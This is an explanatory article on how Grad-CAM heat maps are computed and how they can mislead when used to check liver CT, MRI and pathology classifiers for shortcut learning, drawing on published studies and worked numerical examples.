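# Grad-CAM heat maps in liver imaging and the shortcuts they can miss

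## Liver image classifiers, heat maps and shortcuts

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heat map over an image to mark the parts that most raised a neural network's score for a given answer. Researchers who train networks to diagnose liver disease from scans and tissue slides use it widely, mostly to argue that a network bases its answers on the diseased tissue rather than something incidental. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what these networks do and of shortcut learning, one way they go wrong.

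The networks in question are classifiers: a classifier takes an image and gives a score to each possible diagnosis.

### What liver classifiers decide, and from what

Many liver classifiers predict whether a lesion is hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Radiologists grade the likelihood of HCC with LI-RADS, a standard system based on named imaging features. Sarfati, Bône and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis*, built a classifier for CT scans of lesions up to 40 mm across, because radiologists find those features hardest to assess in small lesions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic contrast-enhanced MRI deep learning model combined with clinical model*, addressed the narrower question of whether a lesion on MRI is HCC or cholangiocarcinoma (cancer of the bile ducts).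 The distinction affects treatment because surgery is the only potential cure for the kind of cholangiocarcinoma they studied, whereas doctors can also treat HCC with ablation or a transplant.

A second group of classifiers deals with cancer that has spread to the liver. Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, used scans of 2,437 patients from four European centres to distinguish patients with bowel cancer metastases from those with other liver lesions or none.

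Doctors need to know the stage of fibrosis, the scarring caused by chronic liver disease, and not just whether it is present. They can slow or even reverse it in the earlier stages, but at cirrhosis, the last stage, the risk of HCC and of death rises sharply, according to *Rapid Liver Fibrosis Evaluation Using the UNet-ResNet50-32 × 4d Model*. The most reliable way to stage fibrosis is a needle biopsy, which is invasive, so a classifier that could stage it from a scan would be useful. In *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared nine such methods on MRI from 610 patients. Pathologists had staged the patients' fibrosis from tissue, on a scale from S1 (mild scarring) to S4 (cirrhosis).

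Pathologists also identify the tumour type from slides, and a network can be trained for this task. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, trained one to tell HCC from cholangiocarcinoma on tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine purple and pink stains.

For CT and MRI of the liver, staff usually inject a contrast agent and scan in several phases as it spreads. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the arterial phase came 20 to 30 seconds after injection, the portal venous phase at 60 to 70 seconds and the delayed phase at 3 to 5 minutes. HCC tends to brighten early and then fade relative to the surrounding liver, so the change between phases provides much of the evidence for a diagnosis. MRI also uses different sequences, which are scanner settings that bring out different properties of tissue.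 In the study by Liu and colleagues, each patient had up to seven sequences, the last acquired about 20 minutes after injection, once working liver cells had taken up the agent. A network can receive several phases at once, stacked like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph.

A whole-slide image, which is a digital scan of an entire tissue section, is too large to process in one piece. Kiani and colleagues cut theirs into patches 512 pixels (about an eighth of a millimetre) on a side and averaged the network's probabilities over 100 patches to classify the slide.

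### From pixels to a class score

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A CNN slides small filters across that grid. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-bright edge, and low where it doesn't. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter responds and how strongly.

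The next layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so later filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns. VGG11, the standard design that Zhang and colleagues adapted, halves the width and height of the maps five times, so a crop of 256 by 256 pixels ends as feature maps of 8 by 8 cells. Their network then applies global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and feeds the means through two final layers to produce the class score, which the network then converts into a probability.

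How does the network come by its filters? They start as random numbers. During training the network processes labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its probabilities lie from the correct labels. The computer then works out gradients. A gradient says how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly: if raising a filter's number by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03, the gradient is 3, and lowering that number should help. Training repeats this adjustment for all the filters over many rounds. (Grad-CAM uses a gradient too, but of the class score with respect to the feature maps.)

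Researchers commonly grade the finished classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Mali and colleagues reached 0.89, which means their classifier scores a random patient with metastases above a random patient without them about 89 times in 100. The AUC does not show which patients the network gets wrong or which features of the image produced the scores.

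### Shortcut learning

A spurious cue is an image feature that correlates with the disease label in the data but is not evidence of the disease. A network may come to rely on such a cue, which is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the now standard description of this problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A model that relies on a spurious cue fails on images where the cue and the disease no longer occur together.

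In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it could only guess, because it had learned where the object was and nothing useful about its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures follow the training pattern, rules based on position, shape or pixel count all get the same score, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses.

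(A CNN would have escaped this particular trap, because its filters respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it lies. It has others to fall into.)

Training can favour the wrong rule because the loss depends only on the network's answer, so a spurious cue that predicts the label reduces the loss as much as the disease does. The network then learns whichever is easier. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual method of adjusting the filters also favours simple functions. Collecting more images of the same kind seldom helps, because they contain the same association.

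### The chest drain

The best-studied medical case of a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. They insert the drain after diagnosing the pneumothorax, so its presence on an X-ray doesn't help them make the diagnosis.

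In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team computed the AUC for each group. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

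The network did worst on patients without drains, for whom a warning would matter most. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated and is usually in little danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. This weakness didn't show in the overall score because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *DETECTING SHORTCUTS IN MEDICAL IMAGES*, found the same pattern with networks trained on another public collection, CheXpert. They tested the networks on a fixed set of 300 healthy images, with neither pneumothorax nor drain, and varied the diseased images. The AUC was 0.85 when every diseased image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. When half of them did, it was 0.81, about what someone unaware of the problem with drains would report.

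The gap alone doesn't prove that the networks used the drain, because patients with drains may differ in other ways that make their X-rays easier to classify, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides a different kind of evidence by changing how drains were distributed in the data. It examined a known difference in how well networks detect pneumothorax in men and in women, who do not have drains equally often. The difference was significant with the original distribution of drains but not after the data were balanced by drain, which is hard to explain if the networks did not use drains.

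The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a newer network trained on X-rays together with medical text and found only a small gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But their test set also included 10,494 images automatically labeled as having a drain and no pneumothorax. When every image shows a drain, the drain can't separate images with a pneumothorax from those without, so a network that relied on it heavily could still produce a small gap. The researchers did see signs of a shortcut in how the network's confidence rose from layer to layer.

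The example also shows why an ordinary test set hides the problem. Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. Both sets then have about the same share of images with drains, so a classifier that relies on drains does well on both.

Testing at another hospital is better, but it isn't guaranteed to expose a shortcut. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert networks on the X-rays that Oakden-Rayner's team had used, all the scores fell, but the gap between X-rays with drains (0.81) and those without (0.66) widened. Both hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the networks could use the same cue at both.

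A fall in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut either. One of the fibrosis methods that Liu and colleagues tested detected cirrhosis with an AUC of 0.86 on patients from the same centres and scanners as its training data, but 0.49, no better than guessing, on patients from a new centre with a different scanner. The new centre also had a different mix of fibrosis stages, which accounted for about 6 of the roughly 20 points that the typical method lost. Two radiologists who read the same contrast-enhanced scans also did worse on those from the new centre. Some of the remaining loss may come from shortcuts, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

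### Two claims made for heat maps

Heat maps are supposed to show what a classifier relies on, which accuracy figures do not measure. A heat map, or saliency map, marks the image regions thought to matter for a model's output. Grad-CAM makes one by adding up feature maps, each weighted by its average gradient for the chosen class.

Liver researchers draw two conclusions from such maps. The first is that heat on the disease shows that the model is sound. Faisal, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *Nurr1 deficiency orchestrates a coupled liver–gut pathological axis*, trained a network on mouse liver slides to recognise animals with a defective gene, reported 99.2% accuracy, and wrote that Grad-CAM "confirms biological interpretability". They split the data by image patch, so tissue from the same mouse could be in both the training and test sets. This makes the accuracy figure weaker evidence,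 so their case depends heavily on the map. Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check that the heat lay mostly within the tumour rather than the background, but warned against reading the maps as explanations of how the model works. Sarfati and colleagues describe activation maps in general as a way for users to check that the tumour contributed to the prediction, and consider that a limited kind of explanation.

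The other conclusion is that heat elsewhere exposes a shortcut. Mali and colleagues saw heat on the metastases when their classifier was confident, and scattered heat, some of it outside the liver, when it was less confident. They inferred from the scattered heat that the model sometimes uses cues outside the liver. *An Attention-Residual Hybrid CNN for CT-Based Multiclass Classification of Alcohol-Related Liver Disease* makes a similar inference from heat outside the liver in some correctly classified scans.

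Both conclusions assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model computed and not merely what a clinician expects. If it isn't, heat outside the liver may lead readers to doubt a model that never used that region. The first conclusion can be wrong even if the map is faithful, because the map gives only a location and a spurious cue can lie in the same place as the tumour.

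## How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Grad-CAM belongs to a family of methods that add up weighted feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family and finds that most differ in how they set the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), the first and simplest of these methods.

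### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues designed CAM for networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer (*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, 2015). The pooling takes the mean of each feature map, and the linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight and adds the products to give the class score. Each class has its own weights, which the network learns in training.

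Let $A^k$ be feature map number $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $A^k_{ij}$ the value in its row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the map. Let $w^c_k$ be the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The score for class $c$ is

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

where the part in brackets is the mean of feature map $k$. Since this calculation involves only multiplying and adding, the order of the additions doesn't matter. Adding over the feature maps first, separately for each cell, gives

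$$S^c = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each cell holds the amount that its location added to the class score, and the cells add up to the whole score. (Linear layers usually also add a constant, the bias, which belongs to no location. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.)

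### A lesion and a surgical clip

Here is an invented example with two filters and feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. A network scores CT scans for HCC. One of its filters responds to lesions and the other to surgical clips, the small metal clips that surgeons leave in the body after some operations. In this scan there is a lesion at the top left and a clip at the bottom right:

$$A^{\text{lesion}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad w = 0.5 \qquad\qquad A^{\text{clip}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad w = 1.5$$

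The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. To get the class activation map, multiply each feature map by its weight, add the two together and divide by the four cells:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

The cells add up to the class score, 1.25. The lesion filter responded more strongly than the clip filter, but the map peaks on the clip because the network gives clips three times as much weight. The map is faithful in this case because 60% of the score came from the clip, and a radiologist who saw the heat there would be right to suspect a shortcut.

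Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, produced a similar situation in a real network and examined it with Grad-CAM. The network was trained to tell cats from cars, and every car in its training set had a small white square in the top left corner. It classified 98.0% of the test pictures correctly when the square was present and 63.0% when it was absent. On pictures with the square, the hottest point of the map was always inside the square for this network and never inside it for a second network trained without the squares.

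### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM requires exactly one linear layer after the pooling. Many networks end differently, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from the standard designs they tested and retrain them. This raised the error rate of one design, VGG, from 31.2% to 33.4% on a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The MRI network of Zhang and colleagues has two layers after the pooling, so no single weight connects a feature map to a diagnosis.

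Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using a gradient in place of the learned weight. The method works on a trained network without changing it:

1. The computer runs the image through the network (the forward pass) and keeps the feature maps and the class scores.
2. The user chooses a class $c$ and a convolutional layer.
3. The computer works backwards from the score $S^c$ to that layer and finds the gradient $\partial S^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map.
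4. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

Here $L^c$ is the heat map for class $c$, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

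6. It rescales $L^c$ to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and lays it over the image in colour, usually with red for the highest values.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is much faster than methods that cover one patch of the image at a time and rerun the network for each patch.

### Where the two methods agree

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM. Each cell makes up $1/Z$ of its feature map's mean, and the network multiplies that mean by $w^c_k$. Raising any cell by a small amount therefore raises the score by $w^c_k / Z$ times that amount:

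$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging doesn't change it, and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$. Putting this weight into the Grad-CAM formula gives the class activation map $M^c$ with its negative values set to zero. In the example, the gradients are 0.5/4 = 0.125 for the lesion filter and 1.5/4 = 0.375 for the clip filter. The cells of the heat map are 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 and 0.375 × 2 = 0.75, as before. (Some versions of CAM leave out the factor $1/Z$, but it multiplies every cell equally, so rescaling removes it.)

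This ending is common. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNets and DenseNets, two of the most widely used designs, among the networks that have it. For these networks, the map before ReLU and rescaling shows exactly how much each location in the last layer contributes to the score, apart from the bias.

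The guarantee is weaker for networks that end in other layers. In a network like that of Zhang and colleagues, every cell still affects the score only through the mean of its feature map, so averaging the gradient loses no information. But the weight is now only a slope, which describes small changes around the given image, and the cells need not add up to the score. In networks that don't pool, the gradient can differ from cell to cell within one feature map, so averaging it can put heat on places the model did not use. Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to prevent this.

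A gradient can also be a misleading measure of importance. Suppose an image contains so much evidence of a tumour that a little more would not change the network's score. The gradient is then close to zero, even if removing all the evidence would lower the score a lot. Eshghi and colleagues argue more generally that gradients measure local sensitivity, which isn't necessarily the same as causal contribution.

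### The choice of class and layer

The user can ask for a map of any class, including one the network didn't predict. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained one map with heat on the cat and another with heat on the dog. But according to *CASE* (2025), many methods of this kind produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

This matters for liver lesions because the competing diagnoses usually concern the same piece of tissue. If a network must choose between HCC and cholangiocarcinoma, heat on the tumour in the HCC map is little help in understanding why the network chose HCC, since the cholangiocarcinoma map may look the same. Comparing the two maps is a simple way to check whether they differ. Finer-CAM, one of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, addresses the problem by showing why one class scored higher than a similar one.

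A less visible choice is whether to take the gradient of the class score or of the probability. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score, before the softmax, which is the function that turns the scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that some software uses the probability instead. The probability of HCC also rises when the score for cholangiocarcinoma falls. With two classes, and $p$ for the probability of the first, the gradient is

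$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p\,(1-p) \left( \frac{\partial S^1}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S^2}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

Rescaling removes the factor $p(1-p)$, so the map from the probability shows the evidence for HCC over cholangiocarcinoma. The map from the score shows whatever raised the HCC score, including features that raised the cholangiocarcinoma score just as much. Both maps are reasonable to use, but they can look different, and both are called Grad-CAM.

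Most users apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise, because later filters respond to more complex patterns while their feature maps still preserve location. When they tried earlier layers, the heat matched the object less well the earlier the layer was. In a ResNet with 200 layers, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but considerably where the network shrinks its feature maps. Two maps of the same scan can therefore differ only because they use different layers, so a study should name the layer it used.

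### What the finished picture leaves out

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that users nearly always look at the enlarged and rescaled picture rather than the grid the method computed. By then, the ReLU, rescaling and enlargement have each removed or added something.

ReLU removes evidence against the class. Suppose the network in the example has a third filter, which responds to harmless cysts and has a weight of −1 for HCC. It gives a response of 2 at the top right. Its mean is 0.5, so it lowers the score by 0.5, from 1.25 to 0.75. Before ReLU, the map shows this:

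$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so the map is the same as before. A reader can't tell that something in the image counted against cancer, or that it cancelled 40% of the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted the heat map to locate the object, and negative values tend to belong to other objects in the picture. Without ReLU, their localization error (the share of photographs in which the method failed to name the object and draw a correct box around it) rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But explaining a diagnosis is a different task, and evidence against the diagnosis may be as important as evidence for it. They also described how reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that lowered the score. A study could print both maps side by side.

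After rescaling, the heat map no longer shows how strong the evidence was. In the original example, rescaling divides the map by its highest value, 0.75, so the clip gets 1 and the lesion gets 0.67. If both filters' responses had been one hundredth as strong, the score would have been 0.0125 instead of 1.25, but the final heat map would have been identical.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and less than one in a quadrillion to either animal. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that the method is robust. A clear, well-placed map can therefore also accompany a diagnosis to which the network assigns almost no probability, so a map needs its class probability printed beside it.

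Rescaling also makes one of Birchfield's results harder to interpret. When the network that had learned to rely on the white square received pictures without one, the map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time. Birchfield interprets this as Grad-CAM detecting the shortcut even when the square is absent. That may be right, but every map that isn't blank has a peak after rescaling, so a peak in the corner doesn't show that anything there raised the score by much.

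Enlarging the heat map to the size of the image adds detail that the network never computed. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A heat map made from the final 8-by-8 feature maps of Zhang and colleagues would have cells of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method of enlargement, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Between a cell with the value 1 and a neighbour with the value 0, the values fall smoothly through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

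The result is a rounded patch with soft edges, which can look as if the network had traced a tumour. The outline comes mostly from the interpolation, so a close match with a lesion's edge is weak evidence that the network used that edge. Small or thin structures may not show up at all. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid is why one of their maps missed the thin frames of some bicycles. The patch can also understate how much of the image contributed to it, because each cell in a late layer depends on a larger part of the image than the square it colours.

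### Variants that change the weights

Grad-CAM is still the standard baseline among these methods, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), but liver studies also use several of its variants. The three below change the weights and keep the other steps, including the rescaling and the enlargement.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to improve maps of images that contain several objects of the same class. They give an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which the filters respond in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM assigns weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object nearly vanishes from the heat map. A liver with one large metastasis and two small ones could present the same problem. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients only:

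$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij} \, \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

Grad-CAM++ uses a longer formula to set the coefficient $a^{kc}_{ij}$ for each cell, with the aim of giving small objects the same prominence as large ones. Lerma and Lucas computed these coefficients for 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all were close to 1/2. A constant factor has no effect after rescaling, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. They also found software that leaves out the negative gradients but still uses the name Grad-CAM. In a pooled network, this drops every filter with a negative weight, such as the cyst filter in the example. These filters can then no longer cancel heat, even in cells where a filter that favours the diagnosis also responds.

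Score-CAM weights each feature map by its measured effect on the class score instead of using gradients. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared three feature maps and showed a case in which the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight did the least to raise the class score. Their method enlarges a feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that only the parts where the filter responded remain visible. It then runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting class score to determine the feature map's weight. A layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 of these runs, which makes the method slow. The masked images also look unlike anything in the training data, and Eshghi and colleagues note that methods of this type can be sensitive to the design of the mask.

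Layer-CAM gives every cell its own weight, namely its gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues developed LayerCAM because maps from the last layer are too coarse for tasks that need exact outlines. They gave each cell its own weight, which let them get usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and combine these with the coarse map from the last layer.

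## Heat maps for liver CT, MRI and tissue slides

The coarse grid of a heat map matters more when the image covers more tissue. A standard network reduces a CT slice of the abdomen, which may be 360 mm wide, to the same few cells as a tile from a tissue slide about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

### What one cell covers

Many standard networks take an image of 224 by 224 pixels and end with feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. On a CT slice 360 mm wide, each cell is about 51 mm across. A round lesion 10 mm across fills only 3% of such a cell. A surgical clip 30 mm from the lesion can lie in the same cell, in which case a heat map made from this grid cannot distinguish the two.

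The enlarged heat map can also show the hottest point in the wrong place. Bilinear interpolation never gives a pixel a higher value than the cells it averages, so the hottest point is at the centre of a cell. If the lesion is in the cell's corner, the hottest point is 36 mm away.

A 16 by 16 grid over the same slice has cells 22.5 mm wide. The 10 mm lesion now fills about 16% of a cell, and the peak can be at most 16 mm off. A clip 15 mm from the lesion can still fall in the same cell.

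| Image | Width covered | Cells across | Width of one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole CT slice | 360 mm | 7 | 51 mm |
| Whole CT slice | 360 mm | 16 | 22.5 mm |
| CT cropped to a box around the liver | 256 mm | 8 | 32 mm |
| CT cropped to a lesion | 60 mm | 7 | 8.6 mm |
| Tissue tile | 112 µm | 7 | 16 µm |

The last row matches the mouse liver tiles that Faisal and colleagues used, which were 224 pixels wide at 0.5 µm per pixel. A liver cell is roughly 20 to 30 µm across, so a heat map of such a tile can highlight a single cell.

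### Colorectal metastases on CT

Mali and colleagues ran the largest of these CT studies, with 2,437 patients. Of these, 710 had colorectal metastases, 1,004 had other liver lesions and 723 had none. They trained the classifier on 1,704 patients and tested it on the other 733. Software located the liver in each scan and cropped the scan to a 256 × 256 × 240 mm box. They also capped the brightness range, so everything denser than 171 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) appeared equally white. Metal and dense bone are both far above that limit, so the network can't tell a clip from dense bone by brightness.

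Their AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.90 when they left out the 20% of patients whose predictions varied most across five versions of the network. (In an earlier preprint, Mali and colleagues reported 0.90 for a larger test set with 197 extra patients, all of whom had metastases.) At the probability threshold they chose, 0.4267, the classifier correctly classified 82% of the patients with metastases and 81% of those without.

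Their network is a transformer, not a CNN, so it has no convolutional feature maps at the end. A transformer cuts the image into small patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every list with a weighted mix of the other patches' lists. To apply Grad-CAM, the software arranges the lists by patch position, so that the first numbers of all the lists form one grid, the second numbers another, and so on. It then uses these grids as the feature maps, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

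Mixing patches makes location less certain. Mali and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, which mixes patches only within the same window and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage. By the last stage, one window usually covers the whole grid, so heat in one cell can come from evidence anywhere in the slice. The team took their maps from a late layer but did not state its grid size. If the layer belongs to the last stage, a standard Swin network would have a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each 32 mm wide. In this version of Swin, the chosen layer also holds only what one attention step adds to each patch's list.

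Two further steps can make the heat map a poor guide to the prediction. The network processes each slice separately, then combines the slices in a weighted average to give one score for the patient. If the software rescales each slice's map separately, a slice that hardly affected the score gets as red a peak as the slice that affected it most. The published maps are also averages over five networks. If one network relied on a clip and the other four on the lesion, the clip would appear at only about a fifth of its original intensity, and readers could easily miss it.

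The article prints four maps, three of them from patients with metastases. For two of these patients, the classifier put the probability of metastases at 0.8, and the heat overlapped the visible lesions. For the third, it put the probability at 0.4, and the heat covered the lesion but also some tissue elsewhere. The fourth patient had no metastases, but the classifier put the probability at 0.6, and the heat spread across the abdomen and was strongest outside the liver.

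Mali and colleagues link low confidence to scattered heat, which they list as a limitation of their study. These four maps are the evidence they show for that link.

The fourth map is from a patient without metastasis, to whom the classifier gave a probability of 0.6. The paper describes this as a lower probability, but it is well above the paper's threshold, so the classifier would have wrongly flagged the patient. Something in the scan raised the score, and it may have been outside the liver. But the map alone can't establish a shortcut, because there was no metastasis to highlight and rescaling makes even a weak, scattered response look strong.

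Another possible shortcut, recognising the scanner, would not show up in any of the four maps, because a scanner's noise pattern has no particular location. Recognising the scanner would help a network predict the diagnosis, since metastases were present in 48% of the patients from Kaunas and 42% of those from Gdańsk, but only 13% of those from Pisa and 7% of those from Umeå. In a preliminary test with a simpler classifier, Mali and colleagues corrected statistically for differences between centres, and the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.72. They took this as a sign that the features were already robust to the choice of centre, but the AUC would also be expected to fall if the classifier had been using the differences between centres. The fall doesn't prove that it was, because when centres differ this much in the proportion of patients with the disease, the correction can also remove real signs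 of disease.

### What cropping decides in advance

A heat map can only show heat on the parts of the image that researchers leave in. Mali and colleagues used a box that contains the liver and a good deal of the area around it, so one of their maps could show heat outside the liver. If they had blanked out everything but the liver, that map would have peaked inside the liver regardless of what the network relied on.

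In *A Multi-Stage Deep Learning Framework with PKCP-MixUp Augmentation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified liver tumours in children on CT, after cropping the images to the region of the lesion to remove irrelevant background. They reported that the heat maps showed more attention to the lesion than to normal liver. That result was likely from the start, because the cropped images contained so little normal liver.

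Heat on the lesion is much weaker evidence in a tight crop than in a full slice. A round lesion 30 mm across covers about 0.5% of a square slice 360 mm wide, so a randomly placed peak would land on it about once in 200 tries. In a crop 40 mm wide, the same lesion covers about 44% of the image, and a random peak would land on it almost half the time. A study that reports heat on the lesion should therefore also give the share of the image that the lesion fills.

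Tight crops do have advantages. They give smaller cells, so it becomes reasonable to ask which part of a tumour the heat covers. Wang, Yang and colleagues found heat on the central scar of focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth for which such a scar is typical, and that is more informative than heat on the lesion as a whole. A crop also removes every cue that lies outside it, so the network can't learn from a drain at the edge of the scan. It does nothing about a clip beside the tumour. Blanking out the background leaves the outline of the organ as well, and its shape may itself be informative. (The next section covers studies that masked parts of UK Biobank scans.)

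### One map for several phases

Radiologists diagnose HCC largely from the change between phases, so they would like to know which phases a classifier used. If the phases enter the network as a stack, a Grad-CAM map can't tell them. Each filter in the first layer has a separate grid of numbers for every phase, but it adds all the products into a single sum:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_{u,v} f^{\,p}_{uv}\, x^{\,p}_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

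Here $x^p$ is the image from phase $p$, $f^p$ is the filter's grid for that phase, and $u$ and $v$ run over the filter's rows and columns. For example, a one-pixel filter might have the value +1 for the arterial phase and −1 for the delayed phase. A lesion whose brightness falls from 5 to 2 gives a response of 3, and so does one whose brightness falls from 3 to 0. The feature map contains only the 3, and later layers mix the phases further. Grad-CAM then produces one grid for the whole stack, so heat on the tumour could equally come from a network that compares the phases or one that uses only the delayed phase.

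The same problem affects CT, and the way researchers print the maps can hide it. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave their network four phases, one taken before the contrast agent and three after, but laid the heat maps over the arterial image alone. A reader could easily conclude that the heat marks something in the arterial phase. They also left out one phase at a time. Leaving out the arterial phase lowered the AUC for telling benign from malignant tumours by 0.04, whereas leaving out the phase before contrast lowered it by 0.57, from 0.97 to about 0.40.

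That second figure needs some caution because the validation set had only 44 patients. An AUC of 0.40 is also worse than guessing, which suggests that the missing phase disrupted the network as well as depriving it of evidence. Even so, unlike the heat maps, the test provides evidence about which phase mattered.

Researchers can get a separate map for each phase if each phase has its own branch of the network up to the mapped layer. *MRI-based deep learning model for early TACE response prediction in HCC* gives an example. In TACE, doctors inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then block it. The arterial-phase map mainly highlighted the part of the tumour that took up contrast. The map for the T2 sequence, which uses no contrast timing, highlighted the whole tumour. Both maps highlighted the tumour's edge.

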